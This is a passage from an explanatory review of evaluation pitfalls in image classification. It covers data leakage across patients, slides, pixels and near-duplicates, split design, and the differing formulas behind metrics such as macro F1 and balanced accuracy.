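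In a further experiment, Li and Oluwadare kept the test slices fixed and changed only the training set. One training set included other slices from the test patients, and the other replaced these with the same number of slices of the same tumour type from other patients. Including the test patients' slices raised balanced accuracy by 0.002 to 0.059, depending on the network and the fold, but only the largest of these gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The experiment cannot separate the effects of anatomy, scanner and tumour location, because slices from one patient share all three.

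The effect can be much larger. In *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage*, Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022) trained one network on collections of images from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which scans thin layers of tissue with light. Kermany and colleagues published one of these collections in several versions, already split into training and test sets.

| Collection | Split at random by image | Scans or patients kept apart | Official split |
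|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue (AIIMS) | 97.8% | 93.5% | none |
| Retina (Srinivasan) | 89.9% | 60.3% | none |
| Retina (Kermany, version 2) | 77.0% | 66.9% | 91.1% |
| Retina (Kermany, version 3) | 73.8% | 67.1% | 70.4% |

In version 2 of Kermany's dataset, the official training and test sets overlap by 92%, while in version 3 they do not overlap. Two papers could both report using Kermany's official split and differ by 20 points for that reason alone. Some published studies trained on one version and tested on the other. The gap between scores on random and separated splits ranges from 4 to 30 points, so readers cannot correct a score inflated by leakage by subtracting a standard amount. Tampu and colleagues suggest that leakage raises scores less on easy tasks, such as telling cancerous from normal breast tissue.

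Many papers still do not put all images of the same patient or object in the same set. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental studies, found that only four of sixteen publications confirmed that they split by patient. Jahan and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of waste images and found 20 that split by image and none that split by object. *More slices, less truth*, a study of heart MRI, notes that papers that choose test images at random usually report accuracies above 95%, while those that test on separate patients report 60% to 90%. Those papers also differ in the diseases and networks they study, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the split.

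### Tiles of one slide

Tiles cut from one pathology slide, like those Syed and colleagues made from the biopsies, share the same stain, thickness and texture of one person's tissue. In *AI slipping on tiles*, Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019) split three collections into training and test sets by tile and then by patient. The accuracies below are for the same type of classifier on a held-out test set.

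| Task | Tiles split at random | Patients kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 11 organs | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Heart failure or not | 97.8% | 91.5% |
| Benign or malignant breast tumour | 99.4% | 92.4% |
| Which of 8 breast tumour types | 94.0% | 64.4% |

The organs are so easy to tell apart that leakage has nothing to add. For the eight tumour types, it adds 30 points.

Cross-validation does not solve the problem if the folds divide the tiles at random. Bussola and colleagues repeated a five-fold cross-validation ten times inside the training set, and for the eight tumour types the average accuracy was 95.9%, close to the 94.0% on their equally leaky test set. Both figures contain the same error, so their agreement does not show that either is accurate. Repeating the cross-validation reduces the uncertainty around a score but does not bring it closer to the performance on new patients.

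They also tested for leakage by giving each patient a random label, shared by all of that patient's tiles, and training the classifier as usual. Because these labels were unrelated to disease, a sound protocol should score at chance level, which is 0 on the Matthews correlation coefficient they used (1 is perfect). On the benign-or-malignant task, the classifier scored −0.07 when no patient was in both the training and test sets, but 0.35 when tiles were split at random. It could only reach the higher score by recognising the patients. Tampu and colleagues ran a similar test on the OCT images, and even the split with 92% overlap gave an inconclusive result (p = 0.071), so passing the test does not prove that a split is free of leakage.

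Newer networks still encode features specific to individual slides. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, tested seven large networks pretrained on pathology images, using nine prostate slides from nine patients. A simple classifier built on the networks' outputs was 20 to 27 percentage points more accurate when trained on other patches from the test slide than when trained on the eight other slides. The eight slides supplied far more training patches, so a shortage of data does not explain the gap.

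Putting each slide in only the training set or only the test set may not be enough either, because one patient can have several slides and one hospital's patients share its equipment. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) treats patches within a slide, slides within a patient and patients within an institution as separate levels. When Syed and colleagues trained networks on duodenal slides, they put each patient in only one set, but slides with each country's tint still appeared in both.

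### Neighbouring pixels of one scene

In remote sensing, a benchmark can be a single image. Salinas, for example, is a 512 × 217 pixel image of farmland that a sensor on an aircraft recorded in more than 200 narrow wavelength bands. Images with this many bands are called hyperspectral. The classifier assigns each pixel to one of 16 types of land cover, and researchers usually choose the training pixels at random.

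Leakage can occur in two ways when training and test pixels come from the same image. Neighbouring pixels in a field are nearly identical, so a test pixel next to a training pixel is almost a copy of it. Many classifiers also take a square patch around each pixel as input, so the patch around a test pixel can contain training pixels. Two patches of radius *r*, each 2*r* + 1 pixels wide, overlap unless their centres are at least 2*r* + 1 pixels apart horizontally or vertically. For 5 × 5 patches (*r* = 2), this distance is 5 pixels.

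*Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) cites recent papers that report 99% accuracy on Salinas. One of these used 0.5% of the labelled pixels for training, about 270 pixels across all 16 classes. Faghih and colleagues built a random split and a spatially disjoint split of the same size. For the disjoint split, they divided each class into connected blocks with a buffer zone between them, then removed every pixel whose 5 × 5 patch reached into another set or the buffer. In the random split, 47.7% of the test pixels touched a training pixel, and in the disjoint split none did.

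A classifier that copies the label of the training pixel with the most similar spectrum had a macro-F1 of 0.929 on the random split and 0.819 on the disjoint one. Macro-F1 averages over classes, counting each equally. The researchers then trained ten models, from classical methods to recent networks, each with 90 rounds of tuning and five random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices made in training). The table lists six of these models.

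| Model | Macro-F1, random split | Rank | Macro-F1, disjoint split | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt2D | 0.988 | 1 | 0.848 | 1 |
| SpectralFormer | 0.971 | 3 | 0.732 | 8 |
| Support vector machine | 0.967 | 4 | 0.813 | 4 |
| ResNet1D | 0.958 | 5 | 0.837 | 3 |
| HybridSN | 0.944 | 8 | 0.703 | 9 |
| PLS-DA | 0.793 | 10 | 0.675 | 10 |

SpectralFormer, a 2022 network, narrowly beat the much older support vector machine on the random split but scored 0.08 lower on the disjoint split. Across all ten models, scores dropped by an average of 0.147 from the random split to the disjoint split when both had the same number of training pixels.

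Leakage probably accounts for only part of the 0.147. Faghih and colleagues removed pixels that were easier than the rest, which made the disjoint test set harder, and the two splits do not test the same pixels. The study also covers only one scene and one way of partitioning it. The two top models had to use 5 × 5 patches instead of the 15 × 15 and 11 × 11 patches of their published versions. The study could not include HyperSIGMA, a large pretrained model that needs a radius of 16, because the scene is too small to have a wide enough training block.

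### Near-duplicate photographs

Photographs from the web can't be grouped by patient or field, but the same picture often circulates in several versions. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for such copies in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used a network to find the most similar training image for each test image. One person then checked the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped when 20 in a row showed different pictures. Most of the matches were versions of the same camera shot with shifted colours or a different crop.

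Barz and Denzler found duplicates for 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100, including a few copies within the test sets. ResNet-110, a standard network, misclassified 26.1% of the whole CIFAR-100 test set but only 2.9% of the images with a copy in the training set. When they replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source and trained six networks, the average error rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100.

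However, the ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only two networks swapped places, with error rates of 3.89% and 3.90%. All the networks had the same copies available, so the advantage was similar for each. An official split with a moderate flaw can still give a correct ranking of classifiers if every paper uses it.

Official splits of other collections have worse flaws. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examines images made by converting the bytes of malicious programs into pixels. On three published splits, scores were 22.0, 15.8 and 1.8 points higher for test images with a near-copy in the training set than for the others, after adjustment for the mix of malware families.

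Removing near-duplicates from the test set may leave the score almost unchanged while other leakage remains. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) found that 460 of the 1,600 official test images in a popular brain MRI collection had a near-duplicate in the training set. They trained nine networks, and balanced accuracy was on average 0.009 higher when those 460 images were excluded from scoring. But most of the remaining test images probably still shared a patient with the training set. Of the 201 test images that the researchers could trace to a recorded patient, 192 had another slice from that patient in the training set. Those slices originally came from the collection that Li and Oluwadare used, where retraining with no patient in both the training and test sets lowered balanced accuracy by three to five points.

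Even with a careful split, test images can leak through pretraining, because a network may have learned from a huge web collection that already contains them. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched seven visual datasets and found overlaps of up to 10% between test images and training or pretraining images. They report that leakage clearly affects scores, usually raising them, though a leaked image with a different label can lower them. In *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), however, a large pretrained network scored almost the same after near-duplicates were removed from its test sets. Two papers that fine-tune different pretrained networks on the same official split may therefore differ in leakage by an amount that is hard to measure.

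### One collection of radiographs under several protocols

*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of how a split interacts with the other choices in a protocol. The researchers used a public collection of children's chest radiographs, also from Kermany's group, labelled "normal" or "pneumonia". Its official split has 5,216 training images, 16 validation images and 624 test images. Sixteen images are too few for tuning, so the researchers took a validation set from the training images, keeping each patient's images in the same set. After they removed identical files, they had 4,420 images for training, 770 for validation and 618 for testing.

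They trained nine classifiers under one protocol, with three random seeds each. One was a small network trained from scratch, and the other eight were well-known networks pretrained on ImageNet. They then changed one choice at a time.

| Choice | Measure | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the eight pretrained networks | AUROC | range of 0.026 |
| Freezing the pretrained weights or fine-tuning them | AUROC | 0.044 on average, 0.103 at most |
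| Decision threshold of 0.5 or one chosen on the validation set | balanced accuracy | 0.090 on average |

With freezing, only the last layer is trained on the radiographs, while fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Vangala and colleagues conclude from these figures that ordinary protocol choices affect the score more than the choice of network does.

The paper's results table does not support that conclusion for freezing versus fine-tuning. The AUROCs of the eight fine-tuned networks range from 0.893 (EfficientNet-B0) to 0.974 (ViT-B/16), a difference of 0.081, or 0.028 among the six best. The average effect of that choice, 0.044, is about half of the full range. The conclusion does hold for the threshold. Changing it moves balanced accuracy by 0.090 on average, while the eight networks differ by at most 0.060 (0.768 to 0.828). The order of the networks also depends on whether they are fine-tuned.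 DenseNet-121 had the highest balanced accuracy of the eight with frozen weights (0.835) and the second lowest after fine-tuning (0.775), although its fine-tuned score varied considerably between seeds.

One classifier in the study received no radiographs, only properties of the image files such as size in bytes, dimensions and compression settings. In five-fold cross-validation on the training images, it separated pneumonia from normal with a balanced accuracy of 0.992, but on the official test set it scored 0.496, which is chance level. The files of the two classes must have been processed differently in the training set, and that difference did not carry over to the test set.

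Networks do not read file properties, but compression and resizing leave traces in the pixels that a network could use. If a team pools all the images and splits them again at random, such traces end up in both the training and test sets. Two published studies pooled the images this way. Stephen and colleagues (2019) reported an accuracy of 0.937, and Kundu and colleagues (2021) reported 0.988 in a cross-validation. On the official test set, Vangala and colleagues' ViT-B/16 had an accuracy of 0.858. The pooled studies used different test images, networks and training settings, and Vangala and colleagues did not run their nine classifiers on a pooled split, so we cannot tell how much of the 13-point gap between 0.988 and 0.858 comes from the split.

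The official test images also differ from the training images in their content. A program that guessed whether an image came from the training or test set reached an AUROC of 0.697, and 0.898 for normal radiographs alone. It reached only 0.542 when distinguishing the researchers' own training and validation sets. No test image had a near-duplicate in the training set, so near-duplicates do not explain the difference. The cause is unknown because the published data do not record where or how the radiographs were taken.

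These measurements cover one dataset. With 618 test images, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.02 either way, so most differences between the pretrained networks could be due to chance. Vangala and colleagues propose reporting seven details with each score, including the split and the threshold.

An official split does not always expose this kind of shortcut. In the brain MRI collection from the same group's other study, a file-only classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.959 on the official test set, because nearly all the images without a tumour came from a separate source in both the training and test sets.

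### Tuning on the test set

A classifier can also gain information about the test images through the researcher's decisions. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) counts it as leakage to use test data to choose a model, combine several models or set a threshold, just as it does when duplicate images or the same patients appear in both the training and test sets.

Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests each on 100 images. Chance moves each result by about three points up or down. If the 20 results were independent, the best would average five to six points above the true value, and a paper that reported it would claim 95% or 96%. Real settings tend to misclassify the same images, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of settings tried, which papers seldom state.

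Vangala and colleagues measured the effect for one setting, the decision threshold, in the pneumonia study. Average balanced accuracy was 0.787 when they chose thresholds on the validation set and 0.870 when they chose them on the test labels, a figure they report only to show the size of the error. Much of the gain came from the shift between the two sets rather than from chance, because a threshold based only on the assumed share of pneumonia cases, without test labels, reached 0.863.

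Preprocessing can also leak information from the test set into training. Tampu and colleagues warn against normalising images with an average brightness computed from the whole dataset, including the test images. They also warn against making rotated or mirrored copies before the split, because copies of one picture can then end up in both the training and test sets.

Cross-validation makes it harder to tune settings without using test images, because every image is a test image in some round. Jahan and colleagues chose their learning rates on objects held out from the first round's training folds, so the first test fold did not affect the choice. But those objects belong to the other four folds, which served as test sets in later rounds. With only three learning rates to choose from, the effect is probably tiny. The strict remedy is nested cross-validation, in which researchers choose the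 settings again in every round using only that round's training images, but this takes several times as much computation.

Unequal tuning also affects comparisons. Faghih and colleagues first gave each of their ten models 30 rounds of tuning, and the ranking changed when they raised the number to 90. If researchers tune their own network thoroughly but run competing networks with default settings, theirs can rank first even on a perfect split.

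### One fixed split or several random ones

A fixed split lets researchers compare results across papers, since every team trains and tests on the same images. It also takes less computation, because each classifier needs training only once. Barnard (2025), in *BenchMake*, wants more scientific datasets to have such a split and offers a program that creates one. The program searches the data for extreme examples and places the items closest to them in the test set. It has no random step, so anyone who runs it on the same data gets the same split.

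Barnard compared BenchMake's splits with established ones and with the average of 20 random splits on ten datasets. In a dataset of credit applicants, for example, the training and test sets differed more under BenchMake, as intended. However, a test set full of unusual cases does not estimate how well a classifier does on typical ones. BenchMake also chooses images by their pixel values alone, so it can put images of the same patient in both the training and test sets.

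The result from any single split depends partly on which images happened to fall into the test set. Tampu and colleagues trained 50 networks on Srinivasan's retinal images, with no patient's images in both the training and test sets. Accuracy averaged 60.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, so one split could easily have given 53% or 68%. The collection has only 45 people, so a few difficult patients can strongly affect the accuracy.

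One ranking in Li and Oluwadare's study depended on chance. When they first split the MRI slices at random, ResNet50 scored 0.004 higher than DenseNet121 in balanced accuracy. DenseNet121 scored higher in three new random splits and in two more runs on the original split with different training seeds. A paper based on the first run alone would have recommended the wrong network, or at least one with no real advantage.

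Several random splits expose this variation, but they make papers harder to compare unless the researchers publish the lists of images. Two teams that each report "an average over ten random splits" have tested on different images, and if either team split by image, more repetitions will not make the results comparable. Jahan and colleagues published the files for their five object-disjoint folds, so other teams can use the same ones. Published folds like these are probably the best compromise for collections with few patients, because they stay fixed and each patient appears in a test set once. For large collections with a sound official split, researchers can report the official score for comparison with other papers and choose settings by cross-validation inside the training set.

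## Different formulas under the same metric name

Two teams can run the same classifier on the same test images and publish different scores because they summarize the confusion matrix with different formulas, often under the same metric name. "Macro F1" can refer to two formulas, "balanced accuracy" to at least two, and even "accuracy" has a second meaning in some papers and software.

### One confusion matrix, five scores

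Suppose a classifier sorts 160 images into three classes, A, B and C, with these results:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly A** | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| **Truly B** | 10 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| **Truly C** | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| **Total** | 104 | 52 | 4 | 160 |

In this layout, a class's precision is the number of correct predictions for that class divided by its column total, and its recall is the same number divided by its row total.

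| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90/104 = 0.865 | 90/100 = 0.900 | 180/204 = 0.882 |
| B | 40/52 = 0.769 | 40/50 = 0.800 | 80/102 = 0.784 |
| C | 4/4 = 1.000 | 4/10 = 0.400 | 8/14 = 0.571 |

Researchers have at least five common ways to turn these figures into one score for the whole classifier:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 134 correct out of 160 | 0.838 |
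| Class-weighted F1 | (100 × 0.882 + 50 × 0.784 + 10 × 0.571) / 160 | 0.832 |
| F1 of averages | harmonic mean of average precision (0.878) and average recall (0.700) | 0.779 |
| Averaged F1 | (0.882 + 0.784 + 0.571) / 3 | 0.746 |
| Balanced accuracy | (0.900 + 0.800 + 0.400) / 3 | 0.700 |

Most of the 14-point spread comes from class C, which has only ten images, six of them misclassified. C has a weight of one sixteenth in accuracy and class-weighted F1, which weight each class by its number of images, but one third in averaged F1 and balanced accuracy, which weight all classes equally.

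An ordinary F1 lies between precision and recall, but the class-weighted F1 here (0.832) is lower than both the class-weighted precision (0.844) and the class-weighted recall (0.838). The documentation for *f1_score* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine-learning library, warns that this can happen. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that class-weighted F1 can rise when the classifier makes an additional mistake. This happens because a misclassified image adds weight to its true class, which may have a high F1. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer this score to accuracy.

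### Micro-averages that equal accuracy

Micro-averaging pools the counts of all classes before computing a metric. In the example, the pooled counts are 90 + 40 + 4 = 134 true positives, 14 + 12 + 0 = 26 false positives, and 10 + 10 + 6 = 26 false negatives.

The last two totals are always equal when every image has one label and receives one prediction. Each wrong prediction is a false positive for the class that the classifier chose and a false negative for the class that the image belongs to. If the classifier gets *r* images right and *w* wrong, then:

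- micro-averaged precision = *r* / (*r* + *w*)
- micro-averaged recall = *r* / (*r* + *w*)
- micro-averaged F1 = 2*r* / (2*r* + *w* + *w*) = *r* / (*r* + *w*)

All three equal accuracy, here 134/160. A paper that lists accuracy next to micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 has reported one number four times.

In their study of duodenal biopsies, Kowsari and colleagues define precision, recall and F1 with sums over all classes in both the numerator and the denominator. Their task has three classes and one label per patch, so all three formulas equal accuracy. These formulas cannot produce the separate F1 scores that the study also reports for each class (0.98, 0.94 and 0.91 in the first test), so Kowsari and colleagues must have computed those from each class's own counts. *HMIC* (2020), a later paper on classifying biopsies in a hierarchy of classes, repeats the summed formulas for precision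 and recall.

Micro-averaged precision and recall need not be equal if an image can have several labels, or if a program accepts every class whose score passes a threshold. *ASMIL* (2026), a paper on pathology slides, states a threshold of 0.5 for all its experiments. If a program applied that threshold to each of three classes separately, an image with scores of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 would get no prediction. This would add a false negative but no false positive, so micro-averaged recall would drop below precision.

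The equality also fails if researchers leave a class out of the sums, as scikit-learn allows for a "negative class". Without class A, the example has 44 true positives, 12 false positives and 16 false negatives, and the micro-averaged F1 falls from 0.838 to 0.759.

### Two formulas called macro F1

Macro F1 counts every class equally, but researchers calculate it in two ways, which Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, named "averaged F1" and "F1 of averages":

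- averaged F1: compute F1 for each class, then take the mean of these values
- F1 of averages: take the mean of the precisions and the mean of the recalls, then compute the harmonic mean of the two

The second formula never gives a lower result than the first. Opitz and Burst proved this by rewriting the difference between them. With P(x) and R(x) for the precision and recall of class x, and *n* classes, the difference is

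1 / (*n* · Σ [P(x) + R(x)]) × Σ [P(x)·R(y) − P(y)·R(x)]² / ([P(x) + R(x)]·[P(y) + R(y)])

where the second sum runs over all pairs of classes x and y. Every term is a square divided by a positive number, so the total cannot be negative. A term is zero when the two classes have the same ratio of precision to recall. In the three-class example, that is true of A and B, whose ratio is 0.96. The whole gap of 0.033 between 0.779 and 0.746 therefore comes from class C, which has perfect precision and poor recall. In the F1 of averages, C's precision of 1.000 raises the average precision and so partly makes up for weak precision in the other classes. In the averaged F1, it can only combine with C's own recall.

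If the classifier recognises at least one image of every class, the two formulas agree only when precision equals recall in each class. They agree only if the ratio of precision to recall is the same in every class. A shared ratio other than 1 would mean that the classifier predicts every class too often or every class too rarely, which is impossible because the number of predictions equals the number of images.

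The gap can approach 0.5. It does so when half of the classes have a precision near 1 and a recall near 0, and the other half the reverse. Every class then has an F1 near 0, but average precision and average recall are both about 0.5. With an odd number of classes the limit is slightly lower, 0.5 − 1/(2*n*²), or 0.44 for three classes. Opitz and Burst illustrate the extreme with this matrix, turned here so that the rows are the true classes:

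| | Predicted a | Predicted b |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly a** | 100 | 0 |
| **Truly b** | 10,000 | 100 |

A two-class classifier could have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.0099 on class a, and the reverse on class b. The mean of its two per-class F1 scores is 0.020, but the F1 computed from mean precision and mean recall is 0.505. Both formulas are called macro F1, so a paper could correctly report 0.505 for this classifier even though it is wrong on 98% of the images. If its 10,000 errors were divided equally between the two classes, both formulas would give 0.020.

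Gaps of that size are rare. In simulations with 2,000 items, Opitz and Burst found differences of up to 2 percentage points when the classes had unequal sizes. With equal sizes and uneven errors, the difference reached 0.8 points for 4 classes and 1.7 points for 13. But papers often claim progress based on a lead of one or two points, which could come entirely from a difference in formulas.

The choice of formula can also change which of two classifiers ranks higher. Opitz and Burst describe a two-class case in which one classifier scores 0.50 by the F1 of averages and 0.49 by averaged F1, while another with a stronger bias towards one class scores 0.55 and 0.48. The ranking also reverses in the three-class example if the classifier is compared with one that correctly labels 93 images of A, 43 of B and 3 of C, and mislabels 7 images of A as B, 7 of B as A, 5 of C as A and 2 of C as B.

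| Score | Original classifier | Rival | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.838 | 0.869 | rival |
| Class-weighted F1 | 0.832 | 0.859 | rival |
| F1 of averages | 0.779 | 0.787 | rival |
| Averaged F1 | 0.746 | 0.737 | original |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.700 | 0.697 | original |

The rival model classified six more images correctly in the common classes and one fewer in the rare class. Two papers could both report "macro F1" for this change, yet one score could rise and the other fall because the papers use different formulas.

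Both formulas remain in use. *ASMIL* defines macro F1 as the averaged F1. *Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (2024), a survey of methods for detecting faults in machinery, defines it as the F1 of averages. *Medical Image Retrieval using Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2017) also calculates the F1 of averages but calls it just "F1 measure". The "macro" option in scikit-learn returns the averaged F1, so a researcher who compares its output with scores from either of the last two papers is comparing different quantities.

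The shared name has put at least one research team at a disadvantage. Opitz quotes a 2023 report by Fang and colleagues, who tuned their system for a language-processing competition but were "not aware that the challenge organizers used a different method", the F1 of averages. Opitz and Burst recommend the averaged F1 because the F1 of averages can give high scores to heavily biased classifiers. They ask researchers to at least name the formula they use.

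### Other meanings of accuracy

scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.balanced_accuracy_score* returns the mean of the per-class recalls, 0.700 in the example, but its documentation notes that other definitions of balanced accuracy exist. The function also has an option that adjusts the result for chance, so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier still scores 1. With three classes, random guessing has an expected balanced accuracy of 1/3, and the adjustment turns 0.700 into (0.700 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.55.

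Some researchers instead average a per-class accuracy that treats each class in turn as positive and all others as negative, and counts true negatives as correct. *Medical Image Retrieval using Deep Convolutional Neural Network* gives this formula for its accuracy. Class C in the example has 4 true positives and 150 true negatives, so its accuracy by this formula is 154/160, or 0.963, although the classifier missed most of the images in that class. The average over the three classes is 0.892, well above the ordinary accuracy of 0.838.

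This inflation grows with the number of classes. Each mistake is an error only for the true class and the predicted class, and counts as correct for the other *K* − 2, so an ordinary accuracy of *a* becomes 1 − 2(1 − *a*)/*K*. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, a classifier that got every image wrong would score 0.998.

*Medical Image Classification Using Transfer Learning and Chaos Game Optimization* (2023) describes balanced accuracy as the average accuracy across all classes, which fits both the 0.700 and the 0.892. Kowsari and colleagues also leave their calculation unclear, because they apply the two-class accuracy formula, with true positives and true negatives, to three classes.

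Some published formulas are misprinted. The 2017 paper on medical image retrieval puts true negatives in the denominator of recall, where false negatives belong. Under that formula, even a perfect classifier would have an average recall of only 1 divided by the number of classes. The paper reports an average recall of 99.77%, so its score must come from the usual formula.

Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five classes with the highest scores, while top-1 accuracy counts only the highest. Researchers introduced the looser rule for collections such as ImageNet, where many classes look alike. An example on the *Accuracy* page of Lightning AI's TorchMetrics documentation shows how much the cutoff can change the result. A classifier scores three images, and the true class never ranks first but ranks second for two of them, so top-1 accuracy is 0 and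 top-2 accuracy is 0.67. With five classes or fewer, top-5 accuracy is always 100%.

### Positive classes, empty classes and default settings

In the invented celiac example, F1 is 0.71 or 0.92, depending on the positive class. For the same 100 predictions, macro-averaged F1 is 0.81, micro-averaged F1 is 0.87 and class-weighted F1 is 0.88.

Software can set the positive class without the researcher noticing. By default, scikit-learn reports F1 for the class labeled 1. If a researcher numbers the classes alphabetically, "celiac" becomes 0 and "healthy" becomes 1, so the function returns 0.92, the F1 for "healthy".

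If a classifier never predicts a class, that class's precision is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Suppose the three-class classifier never predicted C and assigned the four C images it used to recognise to A. Average precision would be 0.534 if the program set C's precision to zero and 0.801 if it skipped the class. The F1 of averages would then be 0.550 or 0.664. This choice does not affect averaged F1 here if the program calculates each F1 directly from counts, since class C has ten false negatives and its F1 is 0.

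When a class has neither images nor predictions, as can happen in a small test set, its F1 is undefined, and the averaged F1 depends on how the software handles that class. By default, scikit-learn sets the undefined F1 to 0 and issues a warning, but a user can set it to 1 or leave the class out of the average. If one of four classes has no test images, a perfect classifier would score 0.75 under the default and 1 under either alternative. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) warn in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* that undefined ratios can crash a program or, worse, give misleading values without the user noticing.

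The averaged F1 also depends on the list of classes. Unless the user supplies one, scikit-learn averages over all classes that occur in either the labels or the predictions. If the example classifier had predicted a fourth class, D, with no test images, for one of the ten A images it wrongly called B, it would still have made 26 mistakes. But the averaged F1 would fall from 0.746 to 0.561, because the average would include a fourth term equal to zero.

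*Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026) reports two macro F1 scores and, unusually, explains how they differ. Its task is to sort images of silicon wafers into eight defect types and a class without a defect pattern. The first score covers all nine classes and all test images. The second covers the eight defect classes and only the images that show a defect. The paper explains that the second score is not the mean of the eight per-class F1 values in its main table, because it excludes the images without a defect, some of which the classifier may mistake for defects. A class with no images and no predictions gets an F1 of 0.

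If class A in the three-class example stood for wafers without a defect, the mean F1 of B and C would be 0.678 on all the images and 0.720 on the images of B and C alone. Both are averaged F1 scores over the same two classes for the same classifier.

Default settings differ between programs and change over time. The first two functions in the table below belong to TorchMetrics, a library of metrics for the neural-network software PyTorch. PyTorch's *torcheval.metrics.MulticlassAccuracy* shares its name with one of them but has a different default. An older version of the documentation for scikit-learn's F1 function, *sklearn.metrics.f1_score*, lists a class-weighted average as the default, whereas the current version requires users with more than two classes to choose an average.

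| Function | Default for several classes | Score on the example matrix |
|---|---|---|
| TorchMetrics, *Accuracy* | pool all classes | 0.838 |
| TorchMetrics, *MulticlassAccuracy* | mean over classes | 0.700 |
| torcheval, *MulticlassAccuracy* | pool all classes | 0.838 |
| scikit-learn, *f1_score* (older version) | class-weighted mean | 0.832 |
| scikit-learn, *f1_score* (current version) | none, the user must choose | 0.838, 0.832 or 0.746 |

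The TorchMetrics documentation gives the same formula for both of its accuracy functions, the share of images for which prediction and label agree. In its example for *MulticlassAccuracy*, the classifier gets three of four images right, but the function returns 0.8333 instead of 0.75 because it averages the per-class recalls 0.5, 1 and 1. A researcher who reports this function's output and copies the formula from the documentation would misdescribe the score.

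### Reasons that papers give for their metric

Opitz examined how the organisers of classification tasks at SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, justified their choice of metric in 42 overview papers from the previous five years. Ten of the papers (23.8%) contained a formula for the metric. Thirty-one gave no reason for the choice or used a stock phrase such as "As is standard", six gave a weak argument, and about five gave a sensible one. Opitz reports seeing the same vagueness in a quick look at other fields, and the macro F1 papers above show that image research has it too.

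Macro F1 was the most frequent metric, often chosen because the classes were imbalanced or because all classes should have equal weight. Opitz points out that macro F1 only partly achieves equal weighting, because each class's precision still changes with the class proportions. Of the metrics Opitz analysed, only balanced accuracy and its close variants are unaffected by those proportions.

The choice of metric can decide which system wins. In a 2017 SemEval task, 37 systems labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and the organisers ranked them by balanced accuracy. Two systems tied for first with 68.1%. The fifth-placed system scored 66.9%, but it had the highest accuracy of the top eight (66.4%) and similar recall for all three classes (64.0% to 69.8%). One of the winners had a recall of 87.8% for one class and 51.4% for another. Opitz considers the organisers' choice legitimate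 but thinks a case can be made for the fifth system, particularly if the mix of positive, negative and neutral tweets is uncertain.

Hand and colleagues found similar reversals when they ranked four classification methods on two public datasets by ten measures. A method's rank could change radically with the measure. They complain that researchers too often choose a measure because others in their field use it, which makes papers easier to compare but does not make the measure suitable for the problem.

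### The dispute over F1 itself

Some researchers think F1 should not be used to compare classifiers, even when its formula is clear. The measure comes from information retrieval. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces it to a 1979 textbook by Van Rijsbergen, who wanted one number to express how well a search balances precision and recall. F1 leaves out true negatives because a search engine correctly excludes a huge number of irrelevant documents, and that number should not affect the score.

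In image classification, the negatives are often people. A healthy patient whom the classifier wrongly flags may have to undergo a biopsy. Christen and colleagues argue that F1 suits only problems in which the negative class is of no interest. They also show that classifiers with very different behaviour can have the same F1. Their three examples each cover 1,000 cases, 300 of them positive:

| Classifier | Missed positives | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
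|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 50 | 100 | 0.714 | 0.833 | 0.769 |
| (b) | 105 | 12 | 0.942 | 0.650 | 0.769 |
| (c) | 20 | 148 | 0.654 | 0.933 | 0.769 |

If the positives were cancer patients, (b) would miss five times as many as (c). Christen and colleagues conclude that researchers should never report F1 without precision and recall.

They also object to the weights hidden in the F1 formula. F1 can be rewritten as a weighted average, *p* · recall + (1 − *p*) · precision, where *p* = precision / (precision + recall). The weight of recall is 0.59 for classifier (b) and 0.41 for classifier (c). They argue that the relative importance of recall and precision should depend on the problem, not on the classifier under test, and liken this kind of comparison to measuring with an elastic ruler.

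Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, goes further and says that a better measure always exists. His main example is the English word "water", which is a noun about 90% of the time and otherwise a verb. A program that always labels it a noun has 100% recall, 90% precision and an F1 of 0.95, although it ignores the rest of the sentence. Powers reports that developers of language software raised their F1 by making programs guess this way. He also objects to averaging F1 over classes or test runs, because each F1 is a proportion of a different, partly fictitious total.

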